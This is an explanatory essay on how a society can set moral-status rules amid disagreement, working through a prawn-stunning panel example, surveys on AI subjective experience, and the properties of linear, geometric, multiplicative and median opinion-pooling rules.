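# How a society can decide about moral status when people disagree about the probabilities

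## What does a society have to decide, and what do people disagree about?

A being has moral status when its interests count for its own sake. Almost everyone agrees that human adults and children have moral status and that cars don't. Less clear cases include farmed prawns and insects, human fetuses, patients who stay unresponsive after a brain injury, brain organoids (small pieces of human neural tissue grown in a dish) and perhaps some AI systems. People disagree about whether such beings can suffer, and about whether the ability to suffer would entitle them to any protection. A society still needs one rule for each case, because a slaughter regulation, for example, either requires stunning or does not. Choosing one rule when opinions differ is a problem for decision theory and political philosophy.

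The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines a being as having moral status if there are moral reasons to treat it in certain ways for its own sake, regardless of the effects on anyone else. A law against scratching parked cars exists for the owners' sake, so it gives the cars no moral status. Immanuel Kant objected to cruelty to animals partly because it might make people crueller to one another. A legislator who bans boiling crabs alive for that reason alone has not granted crabs moral status. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021) describes harming a being with moral status as bad in at least one respect, which leaves room for other considerations to outweigh the harm.

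Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, distinguishes it from consciousness alone. An animal that had experiences, none of them pleasant or unpleasant, would be conscious but not sentient. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1.

Suppose a panel of three has to decide whether farmers must stun prawns before slaughter. Ada leans towards thinking that prawns can feel pain, but she is undecided about whether that ability is enough by itself for an animal to deserve protection. Ben is fairly sure that it is enough, but doubts that prawns can feel pain. Cora is as sure as Ben that it is enough, but thinks it almost impossible that prawns can feel pain. Here, an animal deserves protection, or has moral status, if the law should give some weight to its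 interests for its own sake.

| | Credence that prawns are sentient | Credence that sentience suffices for protection |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Ben | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Cora | 0.01 | 0.90 |

### Four disagreements

Ada and Cora disagree mostly about a question of fact, whether prawns have the capacity. There is evidence on such questions, but it is hard to interpret. Birch puts weight on experiments in which hermit crabs weigh the strength of an electric shock against the quality of the shell they would have to abandon, which suggests that the crab represents the value of what it stands to lose. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, reply that a chess program weighs the loss of a bishop against control of the board, presumably without feeling anything. They also point out that Birch includes crabs, lobsters and some shrimps among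 the animals whose sentience is a realistic possibility but leaves out the penaeid shrimps. Most farmed prawns are penaeids. The omission may reflect how little they have been studied more than what they feel, so even a panel that accepted all of Birch's judgements could still disagree about farmed prawns.

No experiment on prawns will settle whether sentience confers moral status. Kant tied moral worth to rationality, so on the orthodox Kantian view a person who tortures a dog does the dog no wrong. Other philosophers think that agency, the pursuit of goals, is enough with or without feeling. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* points out that sentience and most of its rivals come in degrees, so a theory has to specify both which capacity matters and how much of it a being needs. Ada's 0.60 and Ben's 0.10 are comparable only if Ada and Ben both have the same amount of feeling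 in mind.

A society also has to decide how much a being counts once it is granted moral status. Many philosophers outside the utilitarian tradition distinguish full moral status from lesser degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes full status as including a presumption against killing so strong that it normally holds even when the killing would save several others with the same status. Hardly anyone proposes full status for prawns, but small weights can add up. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong take the common utilitarian idea that concern should be proportional to a being's capacity for good and bad experience, and suppose that an insect has a millionth of a human's capacity. The roughly 10<sup>19</sup> insects alive would then warrant as much concern as 10<sup>13</sup> humans, more than a thousand times the actual human population. A person could be quite sure that prawns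 have moral status and still have no idea whether a shed full of them matters more or less than a farmer's livelihood.

People who agree on all of this can still vote differently, because some are more afraid of false positives (treating a being without moral status as if it had it) and others of false negatives (treating a being with moral status as if it lacked it). Birch opens with a false negative. Kate Bainbridge fell ill with brain inflammation at 26 and lay unresponsive for about five months. Her carers presumed she was unconscious and never explained the feeding tube. When she could communicate again, she described the pain and terror of having her airway suctioned. False positives also do harm, though it is usually less dramatic. If prawns feel nothing, a stunning rule makes farmers buy equipment that benefits no one.

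Birch argues that wrongly denying sentience tends to do terrible harm, while the harms of wrongly assuming it are often milder and easier to control. Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, find this plausible for animals but think that both errors could be grave for AI systems. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong are less convinced even for animals. They say that an appeal to caution doesn't specify which error to avoid. Someone who most fears hurting fish could, out of caution, restrict fishing on suggestive evidence of fish pain, while someone who most fears harming or coercing the people who catch and eat fish could, also out of caution, wait for strong evidence. Comparing the two errors in general also requires knowing how often each occurs and how bad it is, which depends on the disputed science. This seems right as a general point, but Birch's asymmetry looks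 believable for a stunning rule, which leaves the industry in business. A ban on prawn farming would need much more argument.

### From two credences to one

The disagreement about the capacity and the disagreement about what it confers can go into one number:

P(moral status) = P(the being has the capacity) × P(the capacity suffices)

Ada gets 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30, Ben gets 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 and Cora gets 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009. Ada has the most doubts about the ethics, but her result is the most favourable to the prawns, at more than thirty times Cora's.

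Long and colleagues do the same calculation for near-future AI, but split the question about the capacity into two. They think it reasonable to assign a probability of 0.90 to sentience being sufficient for moral status, 0.50 to certain computations being sufficient for sentience, and 0.50 to some AI systems soon being able to perform those computations. The product is 0.225. If each of the three probabilities were 0.25, it would be under 0.02. The product shrinks quickly as claims are added, and each added claim must also be assumed independent of the others.

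Whether a being has a capacity and whether that capacity suffices for moral status may not be independent. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong give the example of panpsychism, the view that everything is conscious. If panpsychism is true and some things lack moral status, then consciousness cannot be enough for moral status. Finding out that a capacity is very widespread would thus be a reason to doubt that it confers much. Suppose Ada reasons similarly about sentience. She gives 0.20 to the possibility that nearly everything is sentient, prawns included, and 0.40 to the possibility that prawns are sentient but most things are not. She puts 0.10 on sentience sufficing if it is nearly universal, and 0.60 if it is not. Her overall credences are still 0.60 that prawns are sentient and 0.50 that sentience suffices. But the probability that both are true is now 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.26,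 a little below the 0.30 that simple multiplication gave. The general fix is to multiply the probability that a being has the capacity by the probability that the capacity suffices, supposing that this being has it.

The formula also requires that no other ground of moral status is in play. If there might be another, the product is only a minimum. Take agency. Birch notes that it is hard to doubt that insects are agents in at least a basic sense, since internal representations of goals guide what they do, and much the same may hold for prawns. He also notes the awkward consequence of treating agency as sufficient, which is that a robotic vacuum cleaner would have moral standing. So Ben might put 0.80 on prawns being agents and 0.10 on agency sufficing, which gives 0.08 by that route, beside his 0.09 by way of sentience. If the two routes are independent, the probability that at least one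 succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.09) × (1 − 0.08) ≈ 0.16

If the two routes aren't independent, Ben's answer could be anywhere from 0.09 (if the agency route never succeeds without the other) to 0.17 (if the two never succeed together). A capacity that he thinks is probably irrelevant can nearly double his answer because prawns very probably have it. Long and colleagues add that a being with both capacities is more likely to matter than a being with only one. The combination is then a possible ground for moral status in itself, so Ben would need a credence for that too.

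### What a probability of a moral claim could mean

When Ben puts 0.10 on prawn sentience, there is presumably a fact that makes him right or wrong, even if nobody ever learns it. It is less clear that there is such a fact for his 0.90 on the claim that sentience suffices for moral status. Long and colleagues describe the worry that science deals in facts, which people can be mistaken about, while values are things people accept or reject. On that view, Ben can accept that claim or not, but he can't be 90 per cent sure of it, because there is no fact for him to be sure about.

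A moral realist, who believes in moral facts, has an easy reply. Long and colleagues offer one that does not depend on realism. People revise their ethical views as they learn more and notice inconsistencies, and a moral probability can be the chance that a view survives this process. Ben's 0.90 then means that he would be surprised if, after a lot of honest thought, he denied that sentience is enough.

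Some philosophers think moral uncertainty is hard to explain if, as non-cognitivists hold, moral judgements express attitudes such as approval or desire instead of beliefs. Sepielli (2012), in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, takes up Michael Smith's objection that moral judgements vary both in how confident people are and in how important they think something is. Ben may be nearly certain that prawn suffering would matter, but think it would matter only slightly. Ada may be unsure whether it would matter at all, but think that if it did, it would matter a great deal. The strength of a desire can represent confidence or importance, but apparently not both. Sepielli argues that some versions of non-cognitivism can represent the two separately, and *Attitudinal Ambivalence* contains another defence, which treats moral uncertainty as a kind of ambivalence. Neither reply commits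 anyone to moral facts, so a panel does not have to settle whether such facts exist before it writes down numbers.

A society should be more careful about what the numbers describe. The essay *Moral uncertainty and moral realism are in tension* distinguishes uncertainty about one's idealised values from having under-defined values. Ada's 0.50 could mean that she expects reflection to give her an answer but cannot guess which. It could also mean that she has no settled view and might never reach one through reflection, in which case 0.50 looks more precise than her view is. If Ada and Ben are each predicting where their own reflection would lead, their credences concern different things, and the average is hard to interpret. The survival reading suits a group better when all three people estimate the same thing, which is whether the view would survive reflection they carried out together.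 Long and colleagues refer to collective views as well as individual ones.

Even if moral credences are meaningful, they might not bear on how the person who holds them should act. Harman (2015), in *The irrelevance of moral uncertainty*, calls the view that they do "Uncertaintism" and rejects it. Her argument is about a single agent. Three people who must share a rule have a separate reason to care about one another's credences, since none of them has an obvious right to impose a conviction on the other two.

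### Letting everyone decide for themselves

Letting people act on their own beliefs about prawn pain is itself a rule, and somebody has to adopt it. Under this rule, those who believe prawns feel pain stun their prawns, and the rest do as they like. If Ada, Ben and Cora own farms of equal size and only Cora declines to stun, a third of the prawns are legally killed without stunning, and whether a prawn is stunned depends on who owns it. Birch considers the same approach for crabs, under which those who deny crab sentience could boil the animals alive, and calls it manifestly the wrong way to handle uncertainty.

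Birch thinks everyone can agree that such a free-for-all is unacceptable. That may be too quick, because there is a respectable case for liberty as the default. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong draw on John Stuart Mill for the rule that people should be restricted only when there is enough reason to believe that they are harming another sentient creature, with the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction. A society may well adopt this rule for prawns, but it would then be deciding for all its members, including Ada, to worry more about false positives than about false negatives. It also could not defend the choice by calling stunning a private matter, because conduct is private when it harms nobody else, and the panel disagrees about whether prawns can be harmed in this sense.

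So the panel needs a method. It can combine its members' credences by a formula, perhaps giving some members extra weight. It can vote, either on the reasons or directly on the policy. It can set a probability above which precautions are required, or run a cost-benefit analysis that weights the prawns' interests by the probability that they have any. It can scale legal rights and representation in a similar way. Or it can pass the question to a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group of the public that hears evidence and deliberates before making recommendations.

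## How far apart are people's estimates?

Ada, Ben and Cora's credences that prawns are sentient run from 0.01 to 0.60. Real surveys about AI systems have found ranges just as wide, among experts as well as the public.

For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and a representative sample of 825 US adults in May 2024. Both groups were asked the same questions about subjective experience, meaning an inner point of view that includes perceptions and feelings such as pleasure and pain. About half of each group estimated the probability that an AI system with subjective experience would exist in 2024, in 2034 and in 2100. Nearly everyone estimated the probability that no such system will ever exist. The ranges below cover the middle half of the answers.

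| An AI system with subjective experience exists | AI researchers: median | Middle half | US public: median | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in 2024 | 1% | 0–10% | 5% | 0–25% |
| in 2034 | 25% | 5–60% | 30% | 6.5–60% |
| in 2100 | 70% | 30–95% | 60% | 24–95% |
| never | 10% | 1–50% | 25% | 3–70% |

The researchers' 25 and 70 per cent are median probabilities, so the first figure does not mean that a quarter of AI researchers expect conscious machines by 2034. Both medians come from only 265 of the 582 researchers, because the others either answered a different version of the question or gave a later date a lower probability than an earlier one.

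The two groups' medians for 2034 are five points apart, but the middle half of each group spans more than fifty points, so knowing that someone is an AI researcher helps very little in predicting their forecast. However, the public gave significantly more probability to "never". Both groups overestimated their own group's median for 2034. The typical researcher guessed 50 per cent, twice the real figure. Respondents who were instead asked for the year in which the probability would reach 50 per cent guessed their own group's median almost exactly.

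Only 6.2 per cent of the researchers who received an invitation took part. The emails mentioned AI but not consciousness, so people with strong views on consciousness had no special reason to reply. The age of the survey is a bigger concern, because AI systems have become far more capable since May 2024 and the same people might give different answers today.

### Specialists

For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in early 2025, including philosophers, AI researchers, professional forecasters and researchers who study digital minds (computer systems with subjective experience). The median estimate was a 90 per cent chance that such minds are possible in principle. The median probability that one would be created by 2030 was 20 per cent, rising to 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100. Only 12 per cent of respondents thought it more likely than not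 that digital minds would never arrive.

Caviola and Saad warn that they probably over-recruited people who find digital minds plausible or important. Yet their respondents' dates are no earlier than those of ordinary AI researchers, whose median year for even odds was also 2050. This may be because Caviola and Saad told respondents to count only minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare, which should make their dates later.

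Philosophers are less sure. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, summarised by Dreksler and colleagues, 39 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that future AI systems could be conscious, and 27 per cent rejected it or leaned against it. Far fewer thought that the AI systems of the time were conscious, with 3 per cent in favour and 82 per cent against. Francken and colleagues surveyed experts at a conference on consciousness in 2018 and 2019, and two-thirds thought that present or future machines could be conscious. Some prominent researchers are doubtful. Schwitzgebel's book *AI and Consciousness* lists the neuroscientist Anil Seth and the philosophers Ned Block and Peter Godfrey-Smith among those who think AI consciousness is a distant prospect, if it is possible at all.

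### What the question asks

A median of 5 per cent for AI in 2024 is compatible with a sizeable minority believing that some AI systems are already sentient. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) cites a representative US survey in which one adult in five believed this. At the start of their survey, Dreksler and colleagues asked for the earliest year in which an AI system would more likely than not have subjective experience, and 18 per cent of the public chose 2024.

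The same list included the capacity for positive states such as pleasure or negative ones such as pain. Only 6 per cent of the public chose 2024 for this capacity, and 47 per cent chose "never", compared with 24 per cent for subjective experience. Researchers were also more sceptical when Dreksler and colleagues asked 254 of them about AI systems able to suffer. A third said that such a system could never exist. The median probability for 2100 was 40 per cent, with the middle half of answers running from 10 to 70 per cent. The median for subjective experience was 70 per cent, even though its definition had mentioned pain. The 40 per cent figure is probably the better starting point for AI sentience, as opposed to subjective experience in general.

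Looser wording has the opposite effect. CIP, an organisation that runs surveys and dialogues with people in over 70 countries, reports that 36.3 per cent of respondents had felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. A person could say yes because a chatbot had comforted them, while being quite sure that it feels nothing.

Other researchers have asked about degrees of consciousness instead of probabilities. In *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, participants on average rated even the most advanced AI about as conscious as an ant and far less conscious than a chimpanzee. The large gap between those animals suggests that prawns would also rate low if the public places them near ants. These ratings don't reveal people's credences, though, because someone who puts an AI beside an ant may be confident that both have slight experience or may doubt that either has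 any. The average also hides a split between the many participants who rated the advanced systems very low and the many others who rated them very high.

People's estimates may differ partly because they mean different things by "conscious". When Dreksler and colleagues asked which capacities consciousness requires, only 53 per cent of the researchers and 51 per cent of the public included subjective experience, which philosophers often treat as what consciousness is. Self-awareness was included by 79 and 88 per cent. So if Ada thinks a machine is 60 per cent likely to be conscious and Ben thinks it is 10 per cent likely, they might agree on everything it can do and feel, and differ only over whether "conscious" requires a sense of self. Averaging their numbers would then combine the probabilities of two different claims.

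Many respondents had probably never thought about the question before being asked for a percentage. Both groups rated their confidence in their own forecasts at only about 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. An answer of 50 per cent can mean that the respondent has weighed the evidence and found it balanced, or has no idea. Caviola (2025), in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, thinks attitudes may still be very malleable for this reason and advises caution in extrapolating from current surveys. He still wants the surveys done now, as a baseline for measuring later changes.

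### Disagreement that survives the facts

Dreksler and colleagues also asked about values, and for some questions told respondents to take the facts as given. Among other things, they asked whether society should protect the welfare of various groups for their own sake. The table gives the percentage who agreed somewhat or strongly.

| Group | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 98 | 96 |
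| Animals | 91 | 91 |
| The environment | 90 | 91 |
| Businesses and organisations | 47 | 49 |
| AI systems with subjective experience | 46 | 43 |
| AI systems without subjective experience | 12 | 22 |

Stipulating that an AI system has subjective experience clearly changes people's answers, but they still disagree. About three in ten people in each group still opposed protecting such a system's welfare, while only about 3 per cent opposed it for animals. But the answers are an imperfect guide to beliefs about moral status. Nearly half of the respondents wanted to protect businesses for their own sake, and presumably few of them meant that a company's interests count apart from those of the people in it. The item on animals is also so broad that one respondent could have been thinking of dogs and another of prawns.

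Support also depends on the kind of protection. 57 per cent of the researchers and 48 per cent of the public agreed that, if they were confident an AI system had subjective experience, the law should protect it from harm and mistreatment. For civil and political rights such as voting, the figures dropped to 29 and 36 per cent.

People also disagree about which capacities matter. Around 40 per cent of each group said that the capacity for pleasure and pain contributes "a great deal" to deserving moral consideration, but 10 per cent of the public and 5 per cent of the researchers said it contributes nothing. The two groups differed more about intelligence, which 31 per cent of the researchers and 14 per cent of the public thought contributes nothing. These answers correspond only loosely to Ada's 0.50 and Ben's 0.90 for the claim that sentience suffices, because a capacity can contribute a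 great deal without being sufficient.

Respondents also said how confident they would need to be that an AI system had subjective experience before they would give it at least some moral consideration. The median was 65 per cent for the researchers and 67 per cent for the public. The middle half of answers ran from 39 to 80 per cent among the researchers and from 40 to 83 per cent among the public. Two people who both put the probability at 50 per cent could therefore easily disagree about whether the system deserves any consideration.

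The public and the researchers gave almost the same forecasts of when AI systems with subjective experience will exist, but 31 per cent of the public wanted governments to ban such systems, compared with 15 per cent of the researchers. The forecasts can't explain that gap. Different values might, but so might other factual beliefs. For example, 59 per cent of the public thought that these systems would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI, compared with 46 per cent of the researchers.

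People's actions may not follow from either kind of belief. According to PRISM's *Lucius Caviola*, the notes to a podcast interview about his research, people refuse to "harm" AI systems in economic games even when they explicitly believe that the systems aren't conscious.

### Will opinion converge?

Caviola, who worked on both the survey of AI researchers and the survey of specialists, expects the disagreement to last. In *AI Consciousness Will Divide Society* he argues that consciousness is hard to define and harder to measure, so evidence may never settle the question. People also have strong motives to believe different things. His earlier essay *AI rights will divide us* points out that companies could lose enormous sums if the AI workers they own came to own themselves, while people who grow attached to AI companions will want to protect them. Others may oppose AI autonomy because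 they fear humans would lose control.

Caviola adds that an AI system's outward behaviour can be a poor guide to its inner workings. An AI companion with a warm voice may seem conscious to its users but lack every mechanism experts look for, while a system running in the background may have those mechanisms but attract no sympathy. He compares this to how people care for pets but overlook animals in factory farms.

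Caviola cites as evidence the survey of philosophers, the answers about rights that he and his colleagues collected, and a US poll from the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, in which 38 per cent thought AI sentience possible, 24 per cent thought it impossible and the rest were unsure. These figures show that people are divided now, but they are much weaker evidence about the future, especially if attitudes are as easy to change as he suspects.

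The state of the science better supports his forecast. Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, notes that theories of consciousness contradict one another, a major experimental test of two leading theories gave mixed results, and experts disagree about when consciousness begins in human infants. She thinks the arguments about AI are unlikely to converge as the technology develops. In his book, also titled *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel argues that thousands or millions of disputably conscious systems will exist before anyone knows whether they are conscious. If so, the public will have no expert consensus to follow.

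There is still a reasonable case for expecting estimates to converge. In *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, participants gave an AI system higher ratings when experts endorsed its consciousness, so a united scientific community might persuade much of the public. Ratings also rose when participants formed an emotional connection with the system. If nearly everybody ends up with an AI companion, opinion could move in one direction without any scientific progress. Opinion could also settle on denial. Caviola treats persistent scepticism as a serious possibility because people have been slow to extend moral concern in the past and a lot of money is at stake. Agreement in either direction could be mistaken.

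People might also agree on what to do while still disagreeing about consciousness. *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement* (2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes that public deliberation could discover or construct an "overlapping consensus", in which people support the same arrangements for different reasons. The survey by Dreksler and colleagues shows some signs of this already. In it, 85 per cent of the public and 68 per cent of the researchers wanted developers to start implementing safeguards now against the risks of AI systems with subjective experience. But the question didn't specify what those risks were or who faced them. Some respondents may have wanted to protect people, and others the AI systems. A safeguard that allows developers to shut a system down at any moment would suit only the first group.

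## How can many probabilities be combined into one?

A pooling rule is a formula that turns several people's credences into one collective credence. The most familiar is linear pooling, which takes the arithmetic average. If Ada, Ben and Cora count equally, their collective credence that prawns are sentient is

(0.60 + 0.10 + 0.01) / 3 ≈ 0.24

Geometric pooling averages odds instead. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so Ada's 0.60 becomes 1.5, Ben's 0.10 becomes about 0.111 and Cora's 0.01 becomes about 0.0101. The geometric average of three numbers is the cube root of their product, here about 0.119. Converting these odds back into a probability gives 0.119 / 1.119, or about 0.11. Multiplicative pooling is the same calculation without the cube root. The odds are then 0.0017, which gives a collective credence of about 0.002.

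| Rule | Formula for n people with credences p and odds o | Panel's credence |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | p = (p<sub>1</sub> + … + p<sub>n</sub>) / n | 24% |
| Geometric | o = (o<sub>1</sub> × … × o<sub>n</sub>)<sup>1/n</sup> | 11% |
| Multiplicative | o = o<sub>1</sub> × … × o<sub>n</sub> | 0.2% |
| Median | the middle credence | 10% |

A group can also give its members unequal weights that add up to 1. Linear pooling then multiplies each member's credence by that member's weight before adding, and geometric pooling raises each member's odds to the power of the weight before multiplying. If a question has more than two possible answers, geometric pooling takes the geometric average of the credences in each answer and rescales the results to add up to 1.

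Cora is the main reason the results are so far apart. In an arithmetic average, her 0.01 has almost the same effect as zero. In a geometric average of odds, her odds are eleven times lower than Ben's, and she lowers the result about as much as Ada raises it. Multiplicative pooling treats each opinion as a separate piece of evidence. Starting from even odds, Ben's opinion counts 9 to 1 against prawn sentience and Cora's 99 to 1 against, while Ada's counts only 3 to 2 in favour. Together they make the odds 594 to 1 against, so the group ends up more sceptical than its most sceptical member.

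Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue that the right formula depends on what the collective probability is for and where the individual probabilities came from. A group may want a probability that fairly represents its members' opinions, or the one their evidence best supports. Dietrich and List think linear pooling can be justified for the first purpose but not the second. For the second, they think geometric pooling suits people who have all seen the same evidence, and multiplicative pooling suits people who each have their own.

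### The case for averaging

Two conditions lead to linear pooling. Event-wise independence requires the group's credence in a claim to depend only on the members' credences in that claim. Unanimity preservation requires that if all the members have the same credences, the group has them too. When there are more than two possibilities, only linear pooling rules meet both conditions. Dietrich and List attribute this theorem, from the early 1980s, to Aczél and Wagner and to McConway.

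A panel deciding only whether prawns are sentient needs two options, but one that also cares how much pain they feel needs at least three. The choice can change the result of geometric pooling. Suppose two people each put 0.50 on prawns feeling no pain. One puts 0.45 on mild pain and 0.05 on severe pain, and the other does the reverse. Linear pooling leaves the group at 0.50 for no pain with either list of options. Geometric pooling does the same if the only options are pain and no pain. With three options, the geometric averages are 0.50 for no pain and 0.15 for each kind of pain, and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises the probability of no pain to 0.625. Whoever writes the list of options can therefore make the group more sceptical about prawn pain than either member. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2024) gives a similar example with heavy and light rain.

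Event-wise independence is less attractive for compound claims. Dietrich and List see no reason why a group's probability for "snow or wind" should depend only on its members' probabilities for that combination, and not also on their probabilities for snow and for wind. The claim that prawns have moral status is also compound, because it combines a factual claim with a moral one. A panel therefore has to choose whether to pool its members' probabilities for the conclusion or for the factual and moral claims that support it.

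Averaging can also be defended on grounds of accuracy. A credence can be scored by its squared distance from the truth, where the truth is 1 if prawns are sentient and 0 if they are not, so lower scores are better. If prawns are sentient, the three panel members' scores average 0.65 and the linear pool scores 0.58. If they are not, the figures are 0.12 and 0.06. Elkin and Pettigrew explain that the linear pool always scores better than the members do on average when their estimates differ. A legislator who uses it can therefore expect to do better than one who defers to a randomly chosen panel member, though that is a weak standard. The geometric pool is not guaranteed to meet this standard. If prawns are sentient, it scores 0.80, which is worse than the members' average of 0.65.

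Averaging also has the practical merit of preserving agreement when everyone on a panel has the same values. If they all expect stunning to do more good than harm, a group that acts on the average of their probabilities will expect this too. Elkin and Pettigrew derive from a theorem by Philippe Mongin that no other rule producing a single probability ensures this. Averaging does not guarantee this when people's values differ, as they do on most panels that discuss moral status.

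### Before or after the evidence

Suppose an experiment produces a result that is four times as likely if prawns are sentient as if they are not. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, anyone who learns this should multiply their odds that prawns are sentient by four. Ada moves from 0.60 to 0.86, Ben from 0.10 to 0.31 and Cora from 0.01 to 0.04. The panel could pool the old credences and then update the collective one, or the members could update first and pool afterwards.

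| Rule | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 55% | 40% |
| Geometric | 32% | 32% |
| Multiplicative | 0.7% | 10% |
| Median | 31% | 31% |

External Bayesianity requires that, when everybody learns the same thing, it makes no difference whether they update their credences before or after pooling them. Geometric pooling meets this requirement because the factor of four multiplies each person's odds, and the cube root of 4 × 4 × 4 is 4, so the pooled odds are also multiplied by four. Dietrich and List warn that without this property, someone who controls a piece of information can influence the group by choosing when to disclose it. If a panel used linear pooling, a prawn producer who had the result could release it before the members stated their credences, and the panel would reach 40 per cent instead of 55.

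Dietrich (2019), in *A theory of Bayesian groups*, calls this failure a "death penalty" for averaging, at least for anyone who thinks groups should learn by Bayes' rule. Elkin and Pettigrew are less worried. In their example, two people are betting on a horse and disagree about whether she won yesterday. When they learn that she did, the one who expected it deserves more weight in the next average. Howard Raiffa showed that linear pooling shifts the weights in this way if the group pools before updating. For the prawn panel, the updated credences average to 55 per cent if Ada's weight rises to about 55 per cent and Ben's and Cora's fall to about 25 and 20. Ada's weight rises because she had thought the experimental result more likely than they did.

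One experiment is weak evidence of how good anyone's judgement is, but the shift in weights follows from Bayes' rule if exactly one of the three has the right view of prawns and each was equally likely at the start to be that person. The producer's trick remains possible as long as nobody has fixed the order of pooling and updating, so a panel that wants to average should agree beforehand to pool once and then update the collective credence.

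### Private evidence and shared evidence

Unanimity preservation gives the wrong answer when people have separate evidence. Dietrich (2008), in *Bayesian Group Belief*, imagines a group whose members all put 0.70 on a hypothesis. If they all started at 0.50 and each reached 0.70 through a private discovery, the group's probability should be above 0.70, because the discoveries together support the hypothesis more than any one of them does. With three independent discoveries, it should be about 0.93. If everyone had started above 0.70, each would have found evidence against the hypothesis, and the group's probability should be below 0.70.

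Multiplicative pooling achieves this. Dietrich and List prove that it is the only kind of pooling for which it makes no difference whether one member learns something before the pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards. The plain version assumes that everyone started from even odds. For other starting points, Dietrich's 2008 paper derives a correction that keeps the shared starting opinion from counting once for every member:

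collective odds = (o<sub>1</sub> × … × o<sub>n</sub>) / (starting odds)<sup>n−1</sup>

The correction is enormous for the prawn panel. If all three members began at 0.50, their present credences combine to 0.2 per cent. If they began at 0.10, the result is 12 per cent, and if they began at 0.01, it is 94 per cent. In the last case, Ada and Ben must each have found strong evidence for prawn sentience, while Cora found no evidence either way. The formula therefore depends heavily on a number that a real panel could not supply, because hardly anyone knows what they would have thought before learning anything about prawns.

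Multiplicative pooling also goes wrong when people have read the same studies. In the example above, all three members learn of one experiment. If they update before pooling, the factor of four enters the product three times and becomes 64, so the result is 10 per cent, compared with 0.7 per cent if they pool first. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) states that pooling and updating on shared evidence give the same result in either order only if the exponents on people's odds add up to 1. In plain multiplication, they add up to the number of people. Elkin and Pettigrew do credit multiplicative pooling with external Bayesianity, but their version of the condition covers only evidence that rules some possibilities out completely, which has the same effect whether it is counted once or three times.

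Members of most groups share only some of their evidence. Weatherson (2021) argues in *Mixing Expert Opinion* that what to conclude when two experts disagree depends on how their evidence is related. One crude way to adjust for partly shared evidence is to choose an exponent between those of the geometric and multiplicative rules. For three people, that range is 1/3 to 1, and an exponent of 1/2 would put the panel at about 4 per cent. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, cite studies in which moving the geometric average of forecasts further from 50 per cent improved scores in forecasting tournaments. But tournament organisers can tune the exponent by checking old forecasts against what happened, and nobody can check estimates of prawn sentience that way.

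### One person's zero

If Cora's credence were exactly zero, the geometric and multiplicative results would both be zero, however confident Ada and Ben were, because the product of the odds would be zero. If Ada were also certain that prawns are sentient, neither formula would give an answer. Dietrich and List therefore define both rules only for people who rule nothing out.

Some theorists want a veto of this kind. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) lists the lack of a veto as a disadvantage of linear pooling. Dietrich's 2019 paper offers the reason that a rational person who is fully certain of something presumably has conclusive evidence or arguments, which the group should accept. That is reasonable for ideally careful reasoners, but people answering surveys give zeros quite freely. The lower quartile of the AI researchers' answers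 to Dreksler and colleagues about subjective experience in 2024 was 0 per cent, so about a quarter of them or more gave zero or something very close to it. A single exact zero would put the geometric pool of all the researchers at zero.

Replacing zeros with a small number does not solve the problem, because the result can depend heavily on the number chosen. If Cora's credence were 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the geometric result would fall from 11 to 2.5 per cent, while the linear result would stay between 23 and 24 per cent. This sensitivity is useful when people have good grounds for very small probabilities, as an engineer might for the failure of a well-tested part. But few people could say whether their probability for prawns is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

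### The median and the range

The median avoids several of these problems. On the single question of whether prawns are sentient, the panel's median is Ben's 10 per cent. The median satisfies event-wise independence and unanimity preservation, gives nobody a veto, and is the same whether pooling comes before or after updating, as the table above shows. It also gives people little reason to exaggerate, since Ada could raise the linear result from 24 to 37 per cent by claiming to be certain, but the median would stay at 10 per cent.

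This does not contradict the theorem about linear pooling, which applies only when there are more than two possibilities. Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, show that other rules can meet similar conditions when a group considers only some claims but not all their logical combinations. With several linked possibilities, the medians may not add up to 1. If three people consider no pain, mild pain and severe pain, and each puts 0.60 on a different one and 0.20 on each of the others, the three medians are all 0.20 and add up to only 0.60. A large minority's probabilities can also have no effect on the median. If Ben agreed with Cora, the median would be 0.01, and it would stay there even if Ada went from 0.60 to 0.99.

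A group can also report the range of its members' probabilities, here 0.01 to 0.60, instead of choosing one number. After the experiment the range becomes 0.04 to 0.86, whether the panel updates before or after forming the range. Elkin and Pettigrew find that keeping the members' separate credences as a set, without filling in the values between them, satisfies every condition on their list, which no single-number rule does. They also point out a serious weakness. Someone who holds or pretends to hold an absurd view can stretch the range until it is almost uninformative, and there is no obvious way to give that person less weight.

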